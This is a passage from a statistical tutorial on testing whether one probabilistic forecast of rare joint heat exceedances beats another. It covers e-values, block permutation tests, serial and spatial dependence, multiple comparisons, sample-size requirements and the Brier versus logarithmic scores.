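*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) develops tests for more general data, where the observations cannot be negative and the null hypothesis is that their mean is at most 1. The tests are valid for any number of cases, as long as each observation has an expected value of at most 1 given all the others. We can apply them here to 1 − d/0.1504, which cannot be negative because A never does worse than B by more than 0.1504 in a single case. This quantity is 0 with an event and about 1.064 without one, and its mean is above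 1 only if A is better. One of the tests, a likelihood ratio, gives a p-value of 1/1.064²⁰, which is again 0.29. With only the general limit of 1 on the difference, the p-value would be 0.83, so it is better to use the limits that the forecasts imply.

### Betting against a forecast

Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use the same information for forecasts that arrive one after another. Their tool is the e-value, which we can think of as the capital of someone who starts with one euro and bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that B is at least as good as A in every case. Let m be the midpoint of the two forecasts and π the bettor's own probability for the event. Each case then multiplies the capital by

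$$\frac{1-\pi}{1-m}\ \text{ without an event,}\qquad \frac{\pi}{m}\ \text{ with an event}$$

With m = 0.06 and π = 0.02, the factors are about 1.043 and 0.333. If the true probability is 0.06, the expected factor is exactly 1, and if it is higher, the bettor loses money on average. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 euros is therefore at most 5%, so reaching it is evidence against the hypothesis at the 5% level.

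Twenty quiet cases raise the capital to only 2.3 euros. The boldest permitted bet, with π = 0, raises it to 3.4 euros but loses everything at the first event. Reaching 20 euros takes 49 quiet cases in a row with the boldest bet and 72 with π = 0.02. Applied to the same 20 cases, the methods give these results for the claim that A is better:

| Method | No event | One event |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test, one-sided p-value | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
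| Paired t-test, one-sided p-value | 0 | 0.42 |
| Bootstrap, 95% interval for expected d | −0.0096 to −0.0096 | −0.0096 to 0.0144 |
| Exact binomial test, one-sided p-value | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| E-value with π = 0.02 | 2.3 | 0.74 |

The forecasts and the value of π may change from case to case, provided the bettor chooses π before seeing the outcome. For forecasts one step ahead, the guarantee needs no assumption about how the cases depend on one another. The bettor can also stop at any time, whereas an ordinary test loses its guarantee if an analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations of 600 cases, a t-test with extra checks after 150, 300 and 450 cases rejected a true null hypothesis 12% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

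These advantages come with a loss of power. In the simulations, the t-test generally detected true differences more often than e-values did, and e-values fell further behind the Diebold–Mariano test for forecasts more than one step ahead, because the e-values for those forecasts are harder to combine.

E-values also test a different hypothesis. Henzi and Ziegel compared two statistical models for forecasting rainfall at Brussels airport, one that used the spread of an ensemble as a measure of uncertainty and a simpler version that did not. For forecasts one day ahead, their mean Brier scores were 0.117 and 0.118. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.07, while the e-value was above 100. The Diebold–Mariano test concerns the average difference, and 0.001 was small compared with its uncertainty. The null hypothesis for the e-value was that the simpler model was at least as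 good every day. Rejecting it shows that the fuller model was better on at least some days, but not that it was better on average.

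## Dependent days, neighbouring places and many comparisons

The permutation test randomly swaps the two models' scores independently for each test case, so it treats each case as independent evidence. But hot days come in spells, and neighbouring places share the same weather. A model that forecasts one heatwave badly may score badly on six consecutive days in twenty neighbouring towns. The test then treats these as 120 independent failures, although they all come from the same mistake.

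Exchangeability within each case is therefore not enough. Suppose two neighbouring grid cells always have the same score difference, which is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. The differences are then both positive or both negative, but the test also includes the two patterns with opposite signs, in which they cancel. These patterns pull the random means towards zero, so the observed lead looks more unusual than it is.

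### The six days copied three times

In the six-day example, B had a lead of 0.127 and a one-sided p-value of 8/64 = 0.125. Suppose we score three neighbouring cells that behave identically, so that each day's difference appears three times. The lead is still 0.127 and we have learned nothing new, but the test now has 18 cases and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sign patterns. B's lead is at least as large as observed in 1,904 of them, so the p-value falls to about 0.007.

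B's lead came from three days with an event. When labels are assigned at random, B is ahead on all three with probability 1/8. After the copying, those days become nine copies with independently assigned labels, and B is ahead on all nine with probability only 1/512. This happens in 512 of the 1,904 patterns. In the other 1,392, one or two of the nine copies have a negative sign, but B's lead is still large enough to count.

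Two copies of each day already give a p-value of 0.025, below the usual 5% threshold. With 15 copies, the p-value is below one in a million. A weather map can easily contain 15 neighbouring cells with almost the same temperature.

### One sign per block

To repair the test, we group the cases that depend on one another into blocks and toss one coin per block. A block can be one day across all places, or a whole hot spell across all places. If T_j is the sum of the score differences in block j, each repetition calculates

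$$D^*=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j\,T_j$$

where n is still the number of cases. In the copied example, each day is a block of three cells. There are again 64 patterns, eight of which reach the observed lead, and the p-value returns to 0.125.

The block patterns form a group in the sense of Hemerik and Goeman, so the proof that the p-value is valid still applies. The null hypothesis is now that swapping the two models' labels throughout any block leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. Cases within a block may depend on one another in any way.

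Giving all the days in a block the same sign leaves fewer possible sign patterns, which raises the smallest possible p-value. Forty days have about a trillion patterns if each day has its own sign. If the 40 days fall into 10 spells, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns remain, and the p-value cannot be smaller than about 0.001. With five whole summers as blocks, it cannot be smaller than 1/32, or about 0.031.

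Hamill's test, as the MATS software applies it, already uses one sign for all places, because it swaps the two models' complete tables for a forecast time. However, it gives each forecast time its own sign, so it assumes that the differences at successive times are independent.

### Dependence that remains after pairing

Bill Moninger, who implemented the test in MATS, discussed this assumption with Hamill and another statistician, Michael Scheuerer. They looked at the critical success index, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Each model's index was strongly correlated from one time to the next, but the difference between the models' indices was not. They concluded that the test needed no correction for dependence in time.

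*Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) reports that even a weak correlation between the differences can matter. Using forecasts made every 12 hours over two and a half years, Geer compared ECMWF's forecasting system with a scientifically identical copy that added up a few numbers in a different order. The tiny rounding differences grew into different forecasts, so any difference in quality was due to chance.

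For large-scale pressure patterns five days ahead, the errors of successive forecasts had a correlation of 0.76. In a related comparison of the system with and without one satellite instrument, Geer found that the paired differences had a correlation of only 0.15 at 12 hours and 0.07 at 24 hours. Yet when he applied an ordinary t-test to 124 blocks of 60 forecasts from the identical systems, it produced too many false alarms. The 95% limits should have been at about ±2.5 standard errors instead of ±2.0.

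The standard correction multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on the correlations, as Gilleland (2023) explains in a talk on forecast comparison. If r_h is the correlation between differences h steps apart, the variance of the mean of n differences grows by a factor of

$$V=1+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)r_h$$

With Geer's correlations, V is about 1.44, so the standard error should be about 1.2 times as large. Geer's own estimate is 1.22. Without the correction, a two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 11% of the time. A permutation test that draws a random sign separately for each forecast has the same problem, because in large samples the means it generates have the same spread that the uncorrected t-test assumes.

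A correlation of 0.15 is also hard to detect with 60 forecasts, because the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.13. Geer found that even with 360 forecasts, the estimated correction could easily vary between 12% and 31% from one experiment to the next, and he recommends a fixed correction instead.

### Joint exceedances can be worse

Geer's two systems were nearly identical, and he averaged their errors over a hemisphere. Score differences between models of joint exceedances can be much more strongly correlated. If each model's forecast probability never changes, the difference d depends only on whether the event happened, so d has the same correlation from day to day as the events.

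Suppose the true joint probability is 0.02, model A always forecasts 0.01 and model B always forecasts 0.03. The two models then have the same expected Brier score. If joint exceedances come in spells that last three days on average, and the chance that a spell ends is the same every day, the correlation between the score differences on successive days is 0.66. Over a 92-day summer, V is then about 4.8. The average over the 460 days of five summers is therefore as precise as an average over about 97 independent days.

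Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, call such a reduced number the effective sample size. They report that Wilks proposed corrections of this kind for the Brier score in 2010, after showing that serial dependence leads to overconfident estimates of skill. Their own simulations show that correlation in the weather does not reliably indicate correlation in the scores. One simulated system had correlated outcomes but uncorrelated scores, and another had the reverse. Analysts should therefore check for correlation in the scores, or in the score differences when comparing two models.

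Jarman and Smith check for dependence in time by shuffling the scores. In another system, they calculated 128 successive scores and averaged them in groups of 16. The variance of these averages was 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling, which destroys any dependence in time. We can do the same with the paired differences. If averages of neighbouring days vary more than averages of shuffled days, neighbouring days need to share a sign in the permutation test. With only a few joint exceedances, however, this check may miss a real dependence.

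### How long should a block be?

Short blocks leave some of the dependence between them, and long blocks leave few patterns. For the two constant forecasts above, with spells of three days on average, the choice has these effects over five summers:

| One sign per | Number of blocks | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error implied by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 460 | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 54% too small |
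| Week | 65 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 16% too small |
| Month | 15 | 0.00003 | 3% too small |
| Summer | 5 | 0.031 | Correct |

Monthly blocks are a reasonable compromise in this example. Whole summers are safer blocks because nine months separate each from the next, but B would need the better score in all five summers for a one-sided test to be significant at the 5% level.

The lead time of the forecasts sets a lower limit on the block length. The short course *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification* (Buschow and Bröcker, 2023) explains that if forecasters use all the available information, their errors are correlated only up to the lead time. Forecasts made five days ahead for Monday and Wednesday may both miss the same change in the weather, because Monday's outcome was still unknown when the forecaster issued Wednesday's forecast. Blocks should therefore be considerably longer than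 five days.

Buschow and Bröcker derived this result to test whether a single forecast is reliable, and differences between two models' scores can remain correlated for longer. If p is the true probability on a given day, then

$$d=(a-b)(a+b-2p)+2(a-b)(p-y)$$

The second term contains the surprise in the outcome, which is unpredictable beyond the lead time. The first term, the difference between the two models' penalties, can persist. If A's probabilities are too low throughout a three-week heatwave, B has the better expected score the whole time, even when the forecasts are made only one day ahead.

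Blocks can also be based on the weather. For example, we could treat hot days as one spell unless at least five cooler days separate them, and place the block boundaries midway through the cooler periods between spells. Every day must belong to a block, including days outside the hot spells. Swapping the models' labels does not change the temperatures, so this rule treats both models the same way, whereas a rule that grouped days by which model was ahead would not. The analyst should also fix the rule before calculating any p-values, since trying several block lengths and keeping the most favourable result would produce extra false alarms.

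Another approach is to keep every day separate and correct the standard error. Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derive such corrections for the Brier score and the skill score. When they applied them to economic forecasts, they found that the usual formulas did not fully account for the uncertainty. The corrections rely on large samples and weak dependence, so they are less suitable for a test period with only three or four hot spells.

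### A million randomizations and 69 summers

A study of European heat shows how much the choice of blocks can matter. Auld, Hegerl and Papastathopoulos (2021), in *Changes in the distribution of observed annual maximum temperatures in Europe*, modelled each year's highest temperature from 1950 to 2018 in about 12,000 grid boxes. In their second-best model, the distribution of these temperatures shifts as carbon dioxide increases, and in their best model its spread also changes.

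The model with changing spread had a better average score than the simpler model in all eight regions, both on the CRPS and on a version of it that gives more weight to high temperatures, but its lead was small. In south-western Europe its CRPS was 0.9557, against 0.9582 for the simpler model. In south-eastern Europe the scores were 1.1025 and 1.1028.

Auld and colleagues tested these leads by randomly reversing the signs of the score differences a million times, with a separate sign for every grid box in every year. Thirteen of the 16 p-values were below 10⁻⁶, which means that no random draw reached the observed lead in those cases. The largest p-value was 0.000084. All 16 remained significant at the 1% level after a correction for testing eight regions.

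The data contain roughly 800,000 annual maxima but cover only 69 summers. One heatwave can produce the hottest day of the year in hundreds of neighbouring boxes. The temperatures are also interpolated from weather stations onto a regular grid, so where stations are sparse, several boxes may depend on the same few thermometers. The test nevertheless treats each box as an independent observation.

If a region has k boxes whose score differences in the same year have an average correlation of ρ, the true variance of the lead is larger than the test assumes by a factor of about

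$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

The average region has about 1,500 boxes, so a correlation of just 0.01 gives a factor of 16 and makes the standard error four times as large. This would raise the p-value for the CRPS in south-eastern Europe from 0.000003 to about 0.13. The 0.01 is only an illustration, because the actual correlation could be higher or lower.

The published version, Auld (2023), acknowledges that one heatwave can affect neighbouring boxes. It widens the confidence intervals for the models' parameters by treating only about a third of the locations as independent, but leaves the test procedure and its p-values unchanged. Applying the same fraction to the test would raise the p-value for south-eastern Europe to about 0.004, which would still pass the 5% threshold after a correction for eight regions, but not the 1% threshold. However, the researchers estimated this fraction for fitting the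 models, and the dependence between score differences may be stronger.

Using one sign per year for a whole region would settle the matter. With 69 years there are about 6 × 10²⁰ sign patterns, so very small p-values would still be possible, but only if the model with changing spread did better consistently from year to year. The test would still assume that years are independent, as the models do.

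Auld and colleagues randomly assigned each grid box's data for each year to one of five parts, and scored each part with models fitted to the other four. When they scored a box in 2003, for example, the data used for fitting included most of its neighbours' values from that summer's heatwave. This may favour the more flexible model, which can adapt more closely to individual heatwaves. Neither separate nor yearly signs would solve this problem, but leaving out whole years would prevent the overlap.

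The uncertain p-values concern whether the spread of the hottest temperatures has changed. They don't cast doubt on the warming itself, since a model with no change over time had a CRPS of 1.0868 in south-western Europe, much worse than both of the other models.

### Several sites and thresholds

Forecasters often compare two models at many places and thresholds, and each added test makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. If the models are equally good, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 34% for eight independent tests and 56% for 16.

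Geer saw this happen with the two scientifically identical systems. He divided the two and a half years into eight periods and compared the systems' forecasts for up to ten days ahead. One of the eight periods showed a significant difference even with corrected standard errors, and five did without the correction. An analyst who looked only at those periods might have wrongly concluded that the order of addition affects forecast quality.

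The tests are rarely independent. Neighbouring sites share heatwaves, and a day on which Paris and Berlin both exceed their 99th percentiles also counts as a joint exceedance at the 95th. One hot day can therefore favour the same model at every site and threshold.

Counting wins is therefore misleading. If the models are equally good, B will lead at all eight sites with probability 1/256 when the sites are independent, but with probability 1/2 when they always behave alike. Geer found the same pattern across lead times. A forecast that is better five days ahead is usually better six days ahead too, and his identical systems could show a consistent lead over three or four successive forecast days by chance.

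The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If each original p-value is valid, the correction keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below the chosen level, however the tests depend on one another. The study by Auld and colleagues corrects for testing eight regions, but this correction does not account for dependence between boxes within a region.

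The Bonferroni correction is also too strict when the tests are strongly correlated. One alternative is to combine the comparisons into a single statistic. For each day, we average the score differences over all sites and thresholds, then toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of that average. All sites and thresholds share the day's toss, so the random patterns preserve the dependence between them. This gives one p-value for whether B is better overall, so no correction is needed. *The Spatial Prediction Comparison Test* (Gilleland and Brown, 2015) describes another test for whole maps that allows for spatial correlation.

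An overall average can hide a site where B is worse. To find out where B leads, we can use the largest lead as the statistic:

1. At each site, divide B's mean lead by its standard error, so that sites with more variable scores do not dominate.
2. Record the largest of these values.
3. Reverse the signs at random, with the same sign for all sites in a block, and record the largest value again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. B's lead at a site is significant at the 5% level if its value exceeds at least 95% of the random maxima.

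If the models' scores are exchangeable at every site, the chance that any site passes this test is at most about 5%. Ehm and Krüger use shared signs in the same way to test many user thresholds together.

The three identical cells from the copied example show how the methods differ:

| Method | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Separate sign for each cell and day | 0.007 |
| One sign per day, average of the cells | 0.125 |
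| One sign per day, largest lead | 0.125 |
| One test per cell, Bonferroni correction | 0.375 |

Using shared signs gives the original p-value again because the three cells together contain only as much evidence as one cell. If the cells were less similar, the p-value for the largest lead would be closer to the Bonferroni value.

Shared signs are especially useful when there are few blocks. With 10 blocks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024, so after a Bonferroni correction for 52 or more comparisons, no lead of one model over the other, however large, could be significant at the 5% level. The p-value for a combined statistic can still be as low as 1/1,024, whatever the number of sites and thresholds.

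## How rare events reduce precision

Even if all test days are independent and we compare the models only once, a test period with only a few joint exceedances is too short to rank most pairs of forecasts reliably. Adding more days helps only if they include more joint exceedances.

### The mean and spread of the score difference

If model A always forecasts a and model B always forecasts b, only the outcome y varies in the paired score difference

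$$d=(a-b)(a+b-2y)$$

For an event with probability p, y has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

$$\text{mean}(d)=(a-b)(a+b-2p),\qquad \text{SD}(d)=2\,|a-b|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose again that the true joint probability in Paris and Berlin is 0.02, B forecasts 0.02, and A forecasts 0.0025. The standard deviation of d is then 0.0049, sixteen times its mean. Even the average of d over 460 days has a standard error three quarters as large as the mean difference we hope to detect.

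Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, derive the same kind of result for any score of a yes-or-no event. They use it to calculate confidence intervals for the difference in score between two earthquake forecasts. If the interval includes zero, they prefer neither forecast, because the two may be similarly good or there may be too little data to tell them apart.

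### How many cases are needed

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed lead must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To have 80% power, the expected lead must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the mean difference roughly follows a normal distribution. The number of cases we need is then

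$$n=\left(2.487\times\frac{\text{SD}(d)}{\text{mean}(d)}\right)^2$$

If B forecasts the true probability, the mean of d is (a − p)², so

$$n\approx\frac{24.7\,p(1-p)}{(a-p)^2}$$

If A forecasts half the true probability, this becomes 99(1 − p)/p:

| True probability | Cases needed | Events expected in them | Summers of 92 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 79 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1,900 | 94 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 4,800 | 97 | 53 |
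| 0.01 | 9,800 | 98 | 106 |
| 0.0025 | 39,500 | 99 | 429 |

The number of cases grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the number of events stays between about 80 and 100. The permutation test gives almost the same answer as the normal approximation here. With 396 cases and a true probability of 0.2, B is significantly better in the permutation test if about 73 or more events occur, which happens about 80% of the time.

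So many events are needed because B has the better average score only if the event frequency is above the midpoint of the two forecasts. When A forecasts half the true probability, that midpoint is three quarters of the true probability. If we expect 100 events, the break-even point is therefore about 75. The count has a standard deviation of about 10, so the expected count is 2.5 standard deviations above the break-even point. If we expect only 16 events, the break-even point is 12, and A has the better score in about one test period in eight.

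Showing that A's probability is too low takes far fewer events than showing that B has the better expected score. Suppose we expect 18 events if B is right and nine if A is right. Fifteen or more events would then occur about 4% of the time if A is right and 79% of the time if B is right. Counting events would therefore require about a fifth as many events as comparing Brier scores, but it would not show that B's forecasts are better, since B could be wrong too.

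Larger errors need less data to detect. If A forecasts 0.0025 instead of 0.02, the formula gives about 1,580 days, or 17 summers, with 32 events. If A forecasts 80% of the true probability, we need more than 600 events.

### Why quiet days add so little

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found the same pattern in a different kind of test, used to detect whether a measured quantity is related to a rare event. In their example, the quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.2 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. The test's power levelled off well below 100% as they increased the total sample from 200 to 2,000 while keeping the number of events at 100.

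The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where n₁ is the number of cases with an event and n₀ the number without one. With 100 of each, it is 0.14. Even an unlimited number of cases without an event could reduce it only to 0.10, because the uncertainty from the 100 events remains.

Huang and colleagues also show that a small random subset of the cases without an event gives their test nearly the same power as the full sample. When comparing forecasts, we can keep a random tenth of the quiet days, but we need to count each of them ten times, because simply dropping quiet days rewards forecasts that are too high. The weighted sum of the score differences then has the same expected value as the unweighted sum over all days. This could save a lot of computing time if each forecast takes a long time to run.

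### The sampling error of a single Brier score

Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived an exact expression for the sampling variance of one model's Brier score B. In the form that METplus' *Appendix D Confidence Intervals* gives for users of its forecast-verification software, the estimated variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\overline{f^4}+\bar y\,(1-4m_3+6m_2-4m_1)-B^2\right]$$

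where the first term in the brackets is the average of f⁴ over all cases, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the averages of f, f² and f³ over the cases with an event. The expression in brackets is the average of (f − y)⁴ minus B², which is the variance of the individual scores.

For a constant forecast of 0.02 and an event frequency of 0.02, the Brier score is 0.0196. Over 460 days, its standard error is 0.0063, about a third of the score. For rare events, this relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of events, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 events.

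We can use the formula to judge whether a single published score is precise. To compare two models, we still need the paired differences, not the error bars of the separate scores.

Bradley and colleagues conclude from experiments with synthetic forecasts that showing a forecast of an infrequent event is skilful takes a few hundred forecast-observation pairs. It can take more if the event is very rare. The forecaster in our earlier example gives a probability of 0.2 in heatwaves and 0 otherwise, for an event that occurs on 2% of days. We would need about 1,030 independent days, including about 21 events, to show with 80% power that these forecasts beat the base rate.

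### Fewer than five events can never be enough

When B's forecast is higher than A's in every case, the permutation test's p-value cannot fall below a certain limit. Suppose that k of the n test cases contain an event. B scores better in those k cases, so d is positive there, and A scores better in the rest, where d is negative.

Consider the sign patterns that leave the k positive differences unchanged. They can only turn negative differences into positive ones, so their mean is at least as large as the observed mean. There are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such patterns among the 2ⁿ possible ones. The one-sided p-value for B is therefore at least

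$$\frac{2^{\,n-k}}{2^{\,n}}=2^{-k}$$

With four events, the p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or 0.0625, however long the test period is. Significance requires at least five events at the 5% level and seven at the 1% level. A two-sided test doubles the p-value and needs one more event in each case. The six-day example had three events and B gave the higher probability every day, so the p-value of 1/8 was the smallest possible.

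This situation always arises when we compare a model of positive dependence with a model that treats the cities as independent and has the same marginal probabilities. The first model's joint probability is higher on every day, whatever the margins are. With a joint probability of 0.0025, five summers contain fewer than five joint exceedances more than 99% of the time. A comparison over such a period is therefore almost certain to find no significant advantage for the dependence model. (A test in the opposite direction has the opposite problem, since it can favour the lower forecasts merely because no event occurred.)

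The lower limit on the p-value is even higher if we give all the days in a block the same sign. A still scores better in blocks without an event, so by the same argument the p-value cannot fall below 2^−k, where k is the number of blocks with an event. If nine joint exceedances fall into four heatwaves, and each heatwave is a block, the p-value is at least 0.0625.

At least five events are needed for a p-value below 0.05, but five are rarely enough. Suppose nine of 460 days are joint exceedances, A always forecasts 0.0025 and B always forecasts 0.02. The smallest possible p-value is 1/512, but the actual p-value is about 0.09. With random signs on the quiet days, B's lead would be at least as large as observed if no more than two of its nine event-day gains became losses. This happens in 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 of the 512 possible patterns of signs on the event days. With these forecasts, the p-value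 would fall below 0.05 only if there were at least 11 events. If the true probability is 0.02, a five-summer test period has that many only about 32% of the time.

### Few events or few cases

Precision can be low because few of the many cases are events, or because few cases remain after we condition on a high threshold. For example, if we score the conditional probability for Berlin only on the days when Paris exceeds its threshold, about 23 of the 460 summer days remain. The event is no longer rare on those days, since Berlin exceeds its threshold on 40% of them.

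Dropping the 95% of days when Paris is not hot can make the comparison more precise, because it removes noise caused by variation in the number of hot days there. If both models give Paris the same marginal probability, that number cannot help us choose between them. It still adds noise to the joint score, because a summer with many hot days in Paris also tends to have many joint exceedances.

Suppose the true conditional probability is 0.4, model B forecasts it correctly, and model A forecasts 0.05 because it treats the cities as independent. We then need about 48 hot days in Paris for 80% power, which takes about 970 summer days, compared with 1,580 for the joint score. For 23 hot days in Paris with nine joint exceedances, the p-value is about 0.07 instead of 0.09. But this approach works only for comparing the dependence in the two models, because it doesn't measure errors in the forecasts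 for Paris.

Raising the threshold can cause both problems at once. The next table assumes that the two temperatures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, that B's conditional probability is right and that A's is half of it:

| Share of days above each city's threshold | Conditional probability | Hot days in Paris needed | Summers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 210 | 23 |
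| 5% | 0.24 | 310 | 68 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 660 | 720 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1,900 | 20,000 |

From the first row to the last, hot days in Paris become a hundred times rarer, and we need nine times as many of them because a smaller share are joint exceedances. If the cities were asymptotically dependent, the conditional probability would approach a positive limit as the threshold rose. The number of hot days needed would then level off too, but collecting them would still take longer and longer.

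### Longer records and simulated outcomes

A longer test period would improve precision, but each model would have to forecast the additional days without having been fitted to them. The climate may also change too much over fifty-three summers to be treated as constant. Rising temperatures would make exceedances of a fixed threshold more frequent, and a model that scores better in early summers may not do so in later ones.

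Running a larger ensemble for each day makes the forecast probability more precise, but it does not solve the problem because each day still has only one observed outcome. The test period would have the same nine joint exceedances whether each forecast used 56 simulations or 7,424.

We can avoid the shortage of events by simulating the outcomes as well. A long climate simulation can supply thousands of summers with the same climate. In simpler simulations, we may know the true probability p in every case. We can then calculate the penalty for each forecast f, (f − p)², without waiting for events.

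Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, compared two kinds of model on artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities. They trained each kind on 30 samples of 65,536 cases and tested them on 16,384 more. The test data would contain only about 16 events with a probability of 0.001, but they could measure the forecasts' errors against the true probabilities instead of relying on those few outcomes.

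Scoring two models against simulated outcomes shows which is better in the simulated climate. If the simulation understates the link between heat in Paris and heat in Berlin, a model with the same fault may get the better score. Simulations are therefore especially useful for planning, for example to estimate how often a test would detect a given error in a real test period of a given length.

### Pooling places

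Forecasters often pool data from many places to get more events. Baggio and Muzy also tested real forecasts of strong wind at 278 weather stations in southeastern France. Their evaluation data had about 616,000 combinations of station and starting time. An event with a probability of 0.002 would occur more than 1,200 times in a sample of that size. But the data come from only 15% of the dates in three years, or about 160 days, and nearby stations often share the same storm, so those exceedances provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent events would.

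Pooling events with different frequencies causes another problem, because common events dominate the average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 100 forecasting questions. Half have a 50% chance of a "yes" and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates has an expected score of 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second.

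One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the 50% questions. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the score on the 50% questions to 0.15. Their average scores are:

| Forecaster | 50% questions | 5% questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
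| Better on 50% questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Predicting rare events perfectly improves the Brier score less than predicting common events moderately better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a measure of calibration.

The logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, narrows the gap in this example but does not necessarily reverse the ranking. Suppose the third forecaster gives correct probabilities of 0.82 or 0.18 on the 50% questions, which produces a Brier score of 0.15. The average logarithmic score is then about 0.338 for the third forecaster and 0.347 for the forecaster who is perfect on rare events.

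Setting thresholds by percentile gives each city the same marginal frequency, but joint frequencies still vary between pairs. Two neighbouring cities may have ten times as many joint exceedances as two distant ones, so the neighbouring pair will usually have more influence on a pooled score. Reporting separate scores for near and distant pairs avoids hiding a poor result for the distant ones.

Scores for amounts, rather than yes-or-no events, have a similar problem. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) explain in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that the CRPS gives more weight to places where the forecasts are more uncertain. In a region with both light and heavy rainfall, it could therefore favour the model that is better in the wet places, even if accuracy matters just as much in the dry ones. They developed a scaled version of the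 weighted CRPS that balances errors in the tail across places.

### Lower thresholds

Lower thresholds produce more events from the same record. In the table for the two cities, lowering the thresholds from the 99th to the 95th percentile reduces the time needed from about 720 summers to 68. At the 90th percentile, 23 summers are enough.

The disadvantage of lowering the threshold is that we test a different event. Two models that agree at the 95th percentile, such as a Gaussian copula and a Brown–Resnick model, can disagree at the 99.9th, and extra data at the lower threshold cannot show which is better at the higher one.

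Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe this limit in general terms by comparing a correct model with one that is the same except that, with a small probability ε, it draws the value from a distribution with a heavier tail. When nε is small, n observations are not enough to distinguish the models. With 460 days and ε = 0.001, for example, the second model has a 63% chance of making no draws from the heavier-tailed distribution in the whole test period. No score can overcome this lack of data, so any conclusion about the far tail must rest on an assumption about how it relates to the observed values.

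One compromise is a threshold-weighted score, which also uses the more frequent events at lower thresholds. Reporting the score at each threshold separately also helps, because if one model's lead shrinks or reverses as the threshold rises, it may not hold at still higher thresholds.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. It is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. When the event happens, the difference between A's score and B's is

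$$-\ln a+\ln b=\ln\frac{b}{a}$$

so it depends on the ratio of the forecasts. Forecasts of 0.0025 and 0.02 differ by ln 8, or 2.08, and so do forecasts of 0.025 and 0.2. With the Brier score, the second pair differs by 0.31 on an event day and the first by only 0.035.

*Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) favors the logarithmic score for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. The logarithmic score also matches the quantity that convolutional neural networks commonly minimize in training.

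The choice of score can change which of two wrong forecasts ranks higher. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.1 and constant forecasts of 0 and 0.25. The Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.0225, so 0 ranks higher. Serafini and colleagues point out that, in general, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above any forecast more than twice the true probability. The logarithmic score ranks 0.25 higher, because a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty.

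Which forecast is better depends on its use, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that we cannot trust the Brier score to choose the better one. In the earlier example, users take precautions when the forecast probability is above θ. The forecast of 0 misleads users with θ below 0.1, and the forecast of 0.25 misleads those with θ between 0.1 and 0.25. The Brier score weights all values of θ equally, whereas the logarithmic score weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This gives much more influence to users who act on small probabilities, so the logarithmic score suits joint exceedances that are worth preparing for even when they are unlikely.

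#### When it needs fewer events

For two constant forecasts, the Brier and logarithmic scores depend only on how many events occur. If model A always forecasts 0.0025 and model B always forecasts 0.02, B has the better Brier score when the event frequency is above 0.01125, and the better logarithmic score when it is above 0.0084. The true probability of 0.02 is further from 0.0084, so we need fewer events to establish that B is ahead on the logarithmic score.

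The same approximation as before gives these numbers of events for 80% power, when events are rare and B is right:

| A's forecast relative to the true probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 32 | 18 |
| Half | 99 | 80 |
| Double | 25 | 32 |

The logarithmic score needs fewer events than the Brier score to distinguish the models if A's probability is too low, but more if it is too high. It therefore helps when comparing a dependence model with an independence model, provided the dependence is real. In the example with nine events in 460 days, the one-sided p-value for B falls from 0.09 with the Brier score to about 0.033 with the logarithmic score. The chance of a significant result over five summers rises from 32% to about 57%.

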